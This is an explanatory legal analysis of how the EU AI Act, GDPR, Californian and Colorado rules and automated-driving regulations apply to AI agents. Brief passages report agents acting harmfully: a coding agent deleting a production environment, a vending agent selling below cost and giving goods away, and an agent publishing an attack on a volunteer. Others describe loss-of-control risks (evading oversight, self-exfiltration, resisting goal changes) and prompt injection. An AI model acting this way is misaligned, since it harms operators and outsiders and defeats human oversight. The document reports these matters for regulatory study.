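Points (a) to (c) largely repeat what the compute threshold already measures. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP will usually score low on all three, so they tend to count against designating the models the power is meant for. Data quality is an exception, because well-chosen data can explain why a small model performs well. The biological sequences in point (d) indicate a particular hazard but are weak evidence of breadth. Qureshi and colleagues rely on them when they propose designating ESM3.

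The Act doesn't weight the criteria or set a minimum number that a model must meet. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, in the preamble, calls for "an overall assessment" and gives examples that include autonomy, scalability and tools. A model could therefore meet few of the criteria and still qualify. The Commission can specify and update the criteria by delegated act, so it could add a numerical measure of autonomy without new legislation.

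### Autonomy and tools in point (e)

Point (e) combines several properties that a model can have independently of one another. The number of tasks a model can do and its ability to learn new ones measure generality, while benchmark scores mainly measure capability. Autonomy and access to tools concern the model's ability to act. Scalability matters for agents because an operator who can run one copy of an agent can often run thousands at once.

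In its answers about AI agents, the European Commission accepts that a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. This is the strongest official support for treating agency as a ground for regulating a model. But it does not make autonomy sufficient, because a factor can change the outcome of an overall assessment without being enough by itself.

The annex also treats autonomy and tools as features of a model, although both depend on the system around it. "The tools it has access to" could mean the tools the provider builds into its own service, such as a web browser and a place to run code. Those would be easy to check, but this reading would miss providers that publish only the parameters and leave the tools to customers. The phrase could also mean the tools customers connect in practice, which would follow the risk more closely but change with every new product.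 Or it could mean the model's skill at using whatever tools it receives. This last reading best fits the rest of point (e), which concerns evaluations of the model's capabilities, and an evaluator could measure that skill before release.

"Level of autonomy" has the same ambiguity. It may refer to how long a model can work without help or to how much freedom its operators give it. The Commission has not chosen between these meanings or set a level that would count as high.

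There is also no agreed test. The combined benchmark score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would reveal little about autonomy. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes adding safety benchmarks for specific risks, such as cyberattacks, to a capability trigger, but describes these benchmarks as still in development. METR's time horizons would come closer to measuring what point (e) describes.

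### Reach and the 10,000 business users

Under point (f), the Commission presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made its model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption is much weaker than the one for compute because it settles only one of the seven criteria, and the provider doesn't have to notify anyone when the model reaches that number. By contrast, the audience threshold in the Digital Services Act triggers duties by itself.

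The word "registered" makes the count easy to verify, but it favours models that people can download freely. If 50,000 European firms download a model without creating an account, it may have no registered business users. A paid service with 10,000 small European business customers who rarely log in would trigger the presumption.

Reach is a reasonable measure of harms that grow with the number of people exposed. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, also written for the Joint Research Centre, gives the example of bias, which becomes a systemic risk when many people use the same model. Reach is a poor measure of agency because it counts customers rather than actions. An insurer that runs 20,000 copies of a claims-handling agent counts as one business user, while 10,000 bakeries that each ask a chatbot for a cake recipe are enough to trigger the presumption.

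### How a designation works

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission's (2025) call for applications to the panel listed alerts about systemic risks among its tasks. An alert must give reasons and have the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

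Under Article 90 of the Act (RGPD, *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*), the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, or that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The second ground does not require the panel to compare the model with the most advanced ones, so it suits a less advanced agent that has behaved dangerously. An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model. The Commission may use its powers to look into the matter after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states.

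A designation takes effect when the Commission informs the provider. Under the compute route, the duties begin as soon as the model meets the condition. An agent built on a smaller model can therefore be on sale for a year before designation without its provider owing any systemic-risk duties.

The provider may ask for a reassessment six months after the designation decision at the earliest, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since that decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. These rules are in the European Commission's *Article 52*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, which also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

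The Commission has had the power to designate models under Annex XIII since 2 August 2025, but no designation has been confirmed. Its guidance on the procedure and on agents names no designated model. More detailed criteria are a low priority for the Commission this year. It can designate a model without them, but the provider could more easily dispute the designation.

### A capable agent below the threshold

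In the earlier distillation example, a company trained the smaller model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, using the outputs of a much larger model. Suppose further training made the smaller model good at operating a web browser and a command line, so that it completes long programming tasks about as often as the leading models. It is clearly worse than they are at science questions and in smaller languages. The company offers it with built-in tools to 3,000 European businesses.

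The model is general-purpose, but its compute is only half the amount that triggers the presumption. The company doesn't have to notify the European Commission, because the Commission's guidelines currently require notification only when a model passes the compute threshold or when a company modifies a model with high-impact capabilities beyond the one-third limit. The Commission would have to learn about the model another way, such as from published test results or an alert from the panel. It could also request the technical documentation, which must include the results of the company's evaluations, unless the model were exempt as free and open-source.

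The evidence on the criteria would be mixed. Size would count against designation, and text input and output would make little difference. With 3,000 business users, the presumption of reach would not apply, though the Commission could still consider the number of users. The Commission could designate the model, but its case would rest almost entirely on one of the seven criteria, point (e), for which the built-in tools and the results on long tasks would be strong evidence.

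Suppose a company publishes only a model's parameters, and a start-up writes the scaffold that makes the model a good agent. Designating the model would place the systemic-risk duties on the original developer, which remains the model's provider. That developer may know little about the start-up's product and cannot change its permissions. This is a good reason for the Commission to be careful about designating a model because of another company's scaffold, even if the combination is dangerous.

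### Whether autonomy could be enough

The argument that autonomy alone could justify designation starts from the words "or an impact" in the AI Act. A model with average abilities could have a large impact if thousands of companies let it act unsupervised. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers available in March 2025, the European Commission accepted that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Since it included scaffolding, the Commission evidently thought the risk could come partly from what is built around the trained network.

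However, Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a mediocre model does not gain such capabilities when its operator stops checking its work. The Commission's guidelines also equate having high-impact capabilities with being among the most advanced models, which seems to be a judgement of the model as a whole.

Whether autonomy can support a designation depends on what it means. If it means the ability to finish long tasks without help, it is a capability, and there is a fair case that a model matching the leading models at it is equivalent to them. The Act doesn't specify whether matching them on one important ability is enough. If autonomy means freedom from supervision, it probably can't support a designation alone, though together with wide use it might show an equivalent impact. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question, and a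 provider can't bring a challenge until there is a designation.

Defining the class by comparison creates another difficulty, because the level that counts as high-impact rises over time. Suppose the Commission designates an agent that succeeds at half of all ten-hour tasks, matching the best models at the time. A year later the best models do the same on forty-hour tasks, and the provider asks for a reassessment. The agent is as capable as before, and its users may have given it more permissions, but its capabilities no longer match those of the best models. The danger that it will delete records or break into a network depends more on its absolute ability and its permissions than on its rank.

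The comparison does keep the class of systemic-risk models small. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a guide to the Act, says that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumes only about 5 to 15 providers will have systemic-risk duties. If the Commission designated every model that works well as an agent, the duties would also apply to many smaller companies they weren't designed for.

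### Agency after the trigger

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to systemic-risk models, covers agency much more fully than the trigger does. Signatories have to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter lists causes such as a model evading oversight, copying itself or resisting changes to its goals.

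The Commission's answers about agents point to several provisions of the chapter:

- Among the capabilities that can be sources of risk are operating autonomously and planning over long periods.
- Among the conditions of use are access to tools, the level of human oversight, and interactions with other AI models and systems.
- Evaluators must test the model with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those it will have in its expected use. They must also match the skill of the people likely to misuse it.
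- Possible safeguards include ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring, which would make it safer for many agents to operate together.

The evaluation rule has the largest practical effect. A provider that expects customers to use its model for programming has to give the model something like a code repository and a terminal and observe what it does over many steps, rather than rely on a written test of programming knowledge.

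Incident reporting also covers some agent behaviour. The guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model among the incidents that providers of systemic-risk models must report. These breaches include cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of the model's parameters, in which the model copies itself out of its provider's control.

Tests with realistic tools would provide the best evidence for designating a small model that performs well as an agent, but only providers of models already designated as posing systemic risk have to run them. The guidelines allow other providers to adopt the safety commitments voluntarily. Independent testers could also fill some of the gap, particularly for models that anyone can download.

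### Signatories and enforcement

*European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), reported that the Commission published the list of signatories in August 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which deals with autonomy and loss of control. Meta declined to sign.

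Meta still has to comply with the Act. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, and it may treat their adherence as a reason to lower a fine. A provider that hasn't signed the Code has to show by other means that it meets its duties, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and can expect more requests for information and access.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models, require safeguards, have a model recalled from the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit therefore applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. Refusing a request for information can be enough for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

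The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules on inspections and has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system during an interaction. This is valuable for testing agents, because an evaluator can stop a long task partway, change the information the agent is working from and watch how it continues. The Commission may set minimum access speeds and make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

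The European Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate models, after checking whether they share owners or staff with any provider or have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings for a fine.

Interim measures require at least a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act. The provider of an undesignated model below 10^25 FLOP has no duty to assess loss of control, so neglecting that risk would not infringe the systemic-risk rules. The Commission would first have to designate the model or find another breach, such as incomplete documentation.

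## High-risk use lists and rules about decisions on people

An agent can fall outside the EU's systemic-risk rules because its model used too little training compute or is too narrow to count as general-purpose. It is still an AI system, however, and the AI Act places strict duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning those intended for certain sensitive purposes. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. These duties depend on the system's purpose, whatever its compute, generality or autonomy.

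### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. One applies to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the safety law requires an outside body to check the product before sale.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, tightened the meaning of "safety component". Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or better performance do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, software that detects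 a hand between the closing doors is a safety component, while software that predicts where the next passenger will get in is a convenience. Operating inside a regulated product is not enough by itself, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The other route is a list of uses. Annex III groups them into eight areas.

| Area | Example of a listed use | Does the system assess or identify individual people? |
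|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by their faces | Yes |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the supply of water or electricity | No |
| Education and training | Scoring exams | Yes |
| Employment | Sorting job applications | Yes |
| Essential private and public services | Credit scoring; deciding who may receive benefits | Yes |
| Law enforcement | Judging how reliable a piece of evidence is | Mostly |
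| Migration, asylum and border control | Examining visa applications | Yes |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge apply the law; influencing how people vote | Partly |

Critical infrastructure is the only area where the harm comes mainly from physical failure. In most of the others, legislators were concerned that a system might treat someone unfairly. The European Commission's introductory page on the law, *AI Act*, explains that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant or benefit claimant was unfairly disadvantaged.

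A system with a listed use can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The article recognises four cases:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter.
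- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment. A school might use it to check whether a teacher's marks are out of line with that teacher's usual marking.
- It does preparatory work, such as translating documents before an official reads them.

The provider makes this assessment and must document it. According to Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*, the draft guidelines discussed below interpret the second case strictly, so a system may refine what a person has produced but may not suggest a substantially different result. None of the four cases applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, for example by predicting their performance at work.

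### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on this classification (datalawgy newsletter, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). It published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July (European Commission, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). There seems to be no final version yet. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to "draft guidance" on 12 November, and Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported no adoption twelve days later. Even a final version would not bind courts.

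The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make the provider's intended purpose central to classification. The evidence for that purpose is what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. A system can be classified as high-risk before anyone has used it for that purpose. Foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

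This works well for a product sold as a CV sorter and badly for a chat assistant or an office agent that customers can use for almost anything. Under the draft, if the provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. The exclusion has to be clear and consistent across all the provider's materials, so a sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a recruiter using the system to rank candidates.

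A provider that does exclude these uses shifts the burden to its customers. If a small firm uses a general assistant to rank applicants although the assistant's terms, manual and advertising all rule this out, the firm may take on the provider's obligations under Article 25, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose (DLA Piper, 2026). The Omnibus requires the original provider to help the new provider with documentation and technical access, unless the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The small firm could therefore owe the full set of duties for a system whose inner workings it can't examine.

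The draft treats elections differently from other areas. According to EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026), it excludes from the high-risk category general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against influencing the vote. It also excludes recommender systems that suggest political material alongside other content, though it accepts that these can influence political opinions.

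The draft assesses linked systems as a whole if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox on Mondaq. Suppose a company uses one agent to collect job applications, another to extract the qualifications, a third to compare them with the job description and a fourth to write the rejection letters. The collecting agent alone might pass as a narrow procedural tool, but together the agents select staff, so the draft treats them as one high-risk system. This prevents companies from avoiding the law by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. The rule also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. However, if the shared purpose is not on the list, linking agents does not make them high-risk, no matter how many there are.

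A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the draft guidelines, a person's involvement cannot change the purpose or area for which the provider intends the system. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classed as high-risk. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a hiring tool can be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision that a person formally makes.

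An employer cannot escape the rules by having someone click "approve" on each decision. Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends on whether it is listed, and its degree of autonomy hardly matters, so adding or removing a supervisor does not change its class.

### The new dates

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The recitals cite late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as the reasons. By October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), one harmonised standard, on quality management, was available and the rest were still in development. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed and will not move automatically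 if the standards are late again.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could buy a ranking program in November 2027 and use it for years without the provider owing any high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### Rules triggered by a decision

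Annex III applies to a system because of its declared purpose, before it has affected anyone. Other laws apply when a system makes or shapes a decision about a person.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the oldest of these rules in force and has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

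The word "solely" leaves a possible loophole, because almost any human participation might seem to take a decision outside the rule. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. European regulators also require the human involvement to be meaningful and carried out by someone with the authority to change the decision.

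In November 2025, the Commission proposed a rewrite of Article 22 that would make automated decisions easier to justify. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Council has agreed its position on the wider proposal to simplify data protection rules. The existing article remains in force while the legislative procedure continues.

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, issued under the state's consumer privacy law, cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that use it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. A decision is significant if it grants or denies someone financial services, housing, education, work or health care. Businesses must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a result, and let people opt out, with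 exceptions such as when they can appeal to a human reviewer.

The Californian test for human involvement is more specific than the one in Article 22. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who signs a list without opening the files does not meet the test. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the technology falls outside these rules. California's separate civil rights rules on employment also cover systems that merely assist a human decision.

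Colorado's law has changed the most. The 2024 version required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users also had to carry out impact assessments. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law, Senate Bill 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 to automated technology that materially influences a "consequential" decision in fields such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, education and health care. It drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. Organisations using the technology must notify people and, after an unfavourable decision, explain the result and offer to correct wrong data and provide a human review.

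| Rule | Condition | If a person makes the final decision | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | The provider intends the system for a listed use | It still applies | 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision significantly affects someone | It does not apply if the involvement is meaningful | 25 May 2018 |
| California, privacy regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | It does not apply if the reviewer meets all three conditions | 1 January 2027 |
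| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | It still applies if the influence is material | 1 January 2027 |

California's privacy regulations and Article 22 come closest to measuring autonomy, because they depend on whether a person really controls the outcome. But they cover only decisions about people, so an agent could transfer a million euros between two company accounts without approval and not trigger either rule.

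### A program that ranks job applicants

Suppose a hotel chain receives 800 applications for 20 jobs. It buys a small program that learned from 5,000 earlier applications how to weight six facts, such as years of experience and languages spoken. The program only multiplies, adds and sorts. It can't plan or use tools.

Training the model took so little compute that a phone could do it in under a second. At six operations per weight per application, one pass through the data takes 6 × 6 × 5,000 = 180,000 operations, and a thousand passes take 1.8 × 10^8. The Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, 10^23 FLOP, is more than 500 trillion times higher.

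This program is still high-risk under the AI Act, since selecting applicants is a listed use. The Article 6(3) exemptions don't apply, because the ranking materially influences who gets an interview and because scoring people on their personal data is profiling. If the chain's staff read only the top 60 files, the rejection of the other 740 applicants is very likely a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The same practice would count as substantially replacing human judgement in California and as materially influencing a consequential decision in Colorado, if those states' laws cover the employer.

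Whether the Act applies depends partly on technique. If a personnel manager had written down "two points per year of experience, three per language", the program might not be an AI system at all, since the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output. According to the Commission's draft, not every automated decision-making system falls within the Act. Article 22, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind.

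Certain users of high-risk systems have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using them. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Private employers do not have to make the assessment, a gap that *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) criticises. The hotel chain would therefore be exempt, but a city council using the same program would not.

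### An agent that decides about nobody

Now suppose the hotel chain also uses three agents. One fixes and deploys its booking website's code, one pays suppliers' invoices, and one manages its servers. Each plans its own steps, uses tools and acts without approval. Each could do far more financial damage in an hour than the ranking program. None of them evaluates people, so their uses aren't listed as high-risk, and they make no decisions that Article 22 or the two American laws cover.

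Nannini and colleagues reach similar results in their survey of common kinds of agent under EU law. Recruitment agents are high-risk. For coding agents, they list the transparency rules and, if the code goes into products with digital elements, the Cyber Resilience Act, a product security law. An accounting agent that reads invoices and triggers payments must comply with data protection law, but is high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. These agents fall under different rules although they share much the same design, a language model that calls tools.

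The use lists leave out some causes of real failures. Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage at the company's cloud business, according to Gardhouse and Oueslati. Amazon has blamed misconfigured access permissions rather than the agent itself, but the use lists don't account for an agent's permissions either.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a milder case, in which Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, choosing stock, setting prices and managing inventory. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, running a machine at the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses were small, but the agent controlled money and purchases for weeks, and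 running a shop is not classed as a high-risk use.

An AI system can also harm people without making a decision about them in the legal sense. In February 2026 an agent wrote and published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. A trigger based on decisions about people would not apply, because the agent did not refuse anyone a job, a loan or a home. The volunteer may have a remedy under other laws, such as those on defamation.

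### Where the lists do reach acting systems

Critical infrastructure is the main exception to the focus on decisions about people. Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An agent that sets pump pressure for a city's water network would be high-risk if its failure could endanger people, even though it makes no decisions about individuals.

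The exception is narrower than its name suggests. The Act's recitals give a fire alarm in a cloud computing centre as an example of a safety component, and exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. An agent that only installs updates and moves workloads between servers seems to fall outside the exception. Under the Omnibus, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance are not safety components, and the provision that brings dangerous ones back in refers to "health and safety", not property. If such an agent could wipe customer databases but not injure anyone, its provider would have a good argument that the high-risk rules don't apply. The argument would fail if an outage could kill people, for example because the servers ran emergency dispatch.

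Adding a small task to an agent's job can also make it high-risk. If the payment agent starts deciding which hotel guests may pay in instalments, it assesses creditworthiness and becomes high-risk. If it freezes a guest's account because it suspects fraud, it probably doesn't become high-risk, because the credit-scoring entry in Annex III excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The guest might still be able to rely on Article 22 if the effect were serious enough. An agent that assigns cleaners to shifts is high-risk if it bases the assignments on their individual behaviour or personal traits, but not if it only matches the number of cleaners to the number of occupied rooms.

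The draft's treatment of general-purpose systems could have the widest effect. An agent sold "for any office task" would be high-risk unless the company consistently excluded hiring, lending and the other listed uses. The high-risk duties, including human oversight, would then cover the whole system, even its work on servers and payments. But the company could avoid these duties by excluding the listed uses in its contracts, manuals and advertising. It would not have to remove any tools or permissions, so the agent could still delete a database.

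### The case for regulating uses

The simplest defence of these rules is that they do what legislators intended, which is to protect people from unfair treatment when a wrong decision denies them a job, a loan or a place at university. A system can do this kind of harm without any autonomy. If the hotel chain's program undervalues applicants who took time off to raise children, it will do so for every vacancy, and giving it more autonomy would not change that.

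Rejected applicants also have little ability to protect themselves. They usually don't know that a program ranked them, can't inspect it and have no contract with its maker. A company whose agent deletes its own database finds out quickly, has a strong reason to prevent it from happening again and can negotiate with its supplier. This difference gives legislators a reason to start with decisions about people. That reason is weaker when an agent's mistake harms outsiders, as when a cloud service fails and its customers' websites go offline.

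A list of uses is also fairly easy to apply, because a company generally knows what it is selling a product for. The list doesn't go out of date when developers find ways to train with less compute. Rules based on such a list can also address autonomy in the duties they impose rather than in the trigger. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European standard on risk management requires providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when identifying its risks.

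The strongest reply is that the Act aims to protect health and safety as well as fundamental rights, but its high-risk list covers safety mostly through regulated products and infrastructure. An agent that moves money or rewrites code can create large risks outside those two categories.

### Criticism of the fit with agents

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but point out that they are not necessarily high-risk. Their deeper objection is that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear boundaries when it reaches the market, a fairly stable level of risk afterwards, and clearly separate roles for the companies that make and use it. An agent can learn from its surroundings, gain new tools and pass work to other agents, so none of these assumptions holds reliably. They argue that rules built around discrete models and systems will probably miss risks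 that arise only once agents are in use.

This criticism would apply even if the list covered more agents, because the duties themselves fit agents poorly. Gardhouse and Oueslati give several examples:

- The accuracy requirement presupposes a correct answer, but there is no single correct way to allocate housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention.
- Providers must guard against specified attacks, such as corrupted training data. The list does not include prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read.
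- Human overseers must be able to stop the system, but stopping an agent halfway through a set of orders or payments may not undo anything or leave matters in a safe state.

Nannini and colleagues are more confident that the Act's existing framework covers agents in principle, but they are just as strict, concluding that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts over time in ways its provider can't trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. The strict reading would keep such agents out of hiring and credit, which are on the high-risk list, but would still allow them to run servers, which the list doesn't cover.

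Gardhouse and Oueslati want the unfinished technical standards, rather than a new list, to address agents explicitly, particularly human oversight, data that agents collect as they work, and open-ended tasks. Standards can improve the duties but cannot extend them to agents outside the high-risk class. For those agents, Gardhouse and Oueslati rely on the rules for systemic-risk models, and want the AI Office to explain what providers must do about foreseeable use in agents.

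The Commission must review the Annex III list every year and can add uses by delegated act. Article 7 requires it to weigh several factors, including "the extent to which the AI system acts autonomously" and a person's ability to override it. This is the clearest place in the high-risk rules where autonomy can influence what the law covers. But the Commission can add only uses that fall within the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as those already listed. It could add an agent that runs part of an electricity network. An agent that maintains a retailer's code or pays its bills fits none of the eight areas, so covering it would take an amendment by Parliament and the member states.

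## Sectoral rules that regulate machine autonomy directly

Some rules for road vehicles, securities trading, weapons and machinery apply because a machine acts without a person approving each step, whether it runs on a large neural network or a few hundred lines of ordinary code. The AI Act's high-risk class instead depends on what a system is for, so removing the human supervisor doesn't change a system's class.

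### Automated driving

SAE International, an engineering association, divides driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016, which regulators and manufacturers widely use.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or intervenes briefly, as in emergency braking | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Driver | Driver |
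| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Drives by itself in limited conditions | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives by itself in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Drives by itself wherever a human driver could | System | System |

The levels describe how the manufacturer has divided the work between the car and the person, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 system that can handle most city streets may be more capable than a Level 4 shuttle on one kilometre of private road, but only the shuttle runs without a person watching. The main legal boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3, the first level at which the person may stop watching the road.

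The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes common vehicle standards, adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, quotes the rules' definition of such a system as "collective hardware and software capable of continuously performing the entire Dynamic Driving Task". This task includes perceiving the surroundings, deciding how to move and controlling the vehicle, but not choosing the destination or planning the route. The trigger is therefore a system's ability to do all of the driving once a person has decided where to go.

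*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (CTV News) reports that the rules don't cover assisted systems, which leaves out Level 2. *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (electrive, 2026) links the rules to Level 4 and above, but they also cover systems that correspond to Level 3, in which a "fallback user" has to resume control on request.

Manufacturers must describe the conditions in which the system may drive, called its operational design domain. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, lists area, road type, speed limits, weather and lighting among these conditions. A company might limit its system to motorways in daylight without snow. The draft required manufacturers to write a "safety case" instead of meeting numerical performance thresholds. A safety case is a structured argument,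 with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk, judged against a competent human driver.

If the system relies on a fallback user, it must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, which the rules call a mitigated risk condition. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that systems with no fallback user are not held to a lower standard, and must aim to stop the car somewhere safe and legal when it leaves its permitted conditions.

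Handing control back to a driver safely is difficult, and experts were still working on the details in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists proposals from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road safety group. Under these proposals, the car would reduce its control gradually and take it back if the person drove unsafely. Touching the steering wheel would no longer be enough, and the person would have to be in a position to operate the controls and have responded properly to the request to take over.

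The rules do not yet apply. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put their entry into force about a month away, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of the 62 parties to the underlying 1958 agreement object, which means at least 13. That is unlikely, since more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. The regulation should therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027.

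Under that agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong to a separate 1998 agreement, which requires each member to decide how to put the same rules into national law. The US road safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that a country can decline to adopt them if it gives notice of its reasons. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027.

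### The British test and the person in the car

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a test that a vehicle passes if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". Travel is autonomous under the Act if the vehicle's own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Autonomy determines whether a vehicle needs authorisation under the Act, which it gets partly on the basis of its capability. The test takes account of location and circumstances, so the same car could pass for motorways and fail for city centres.

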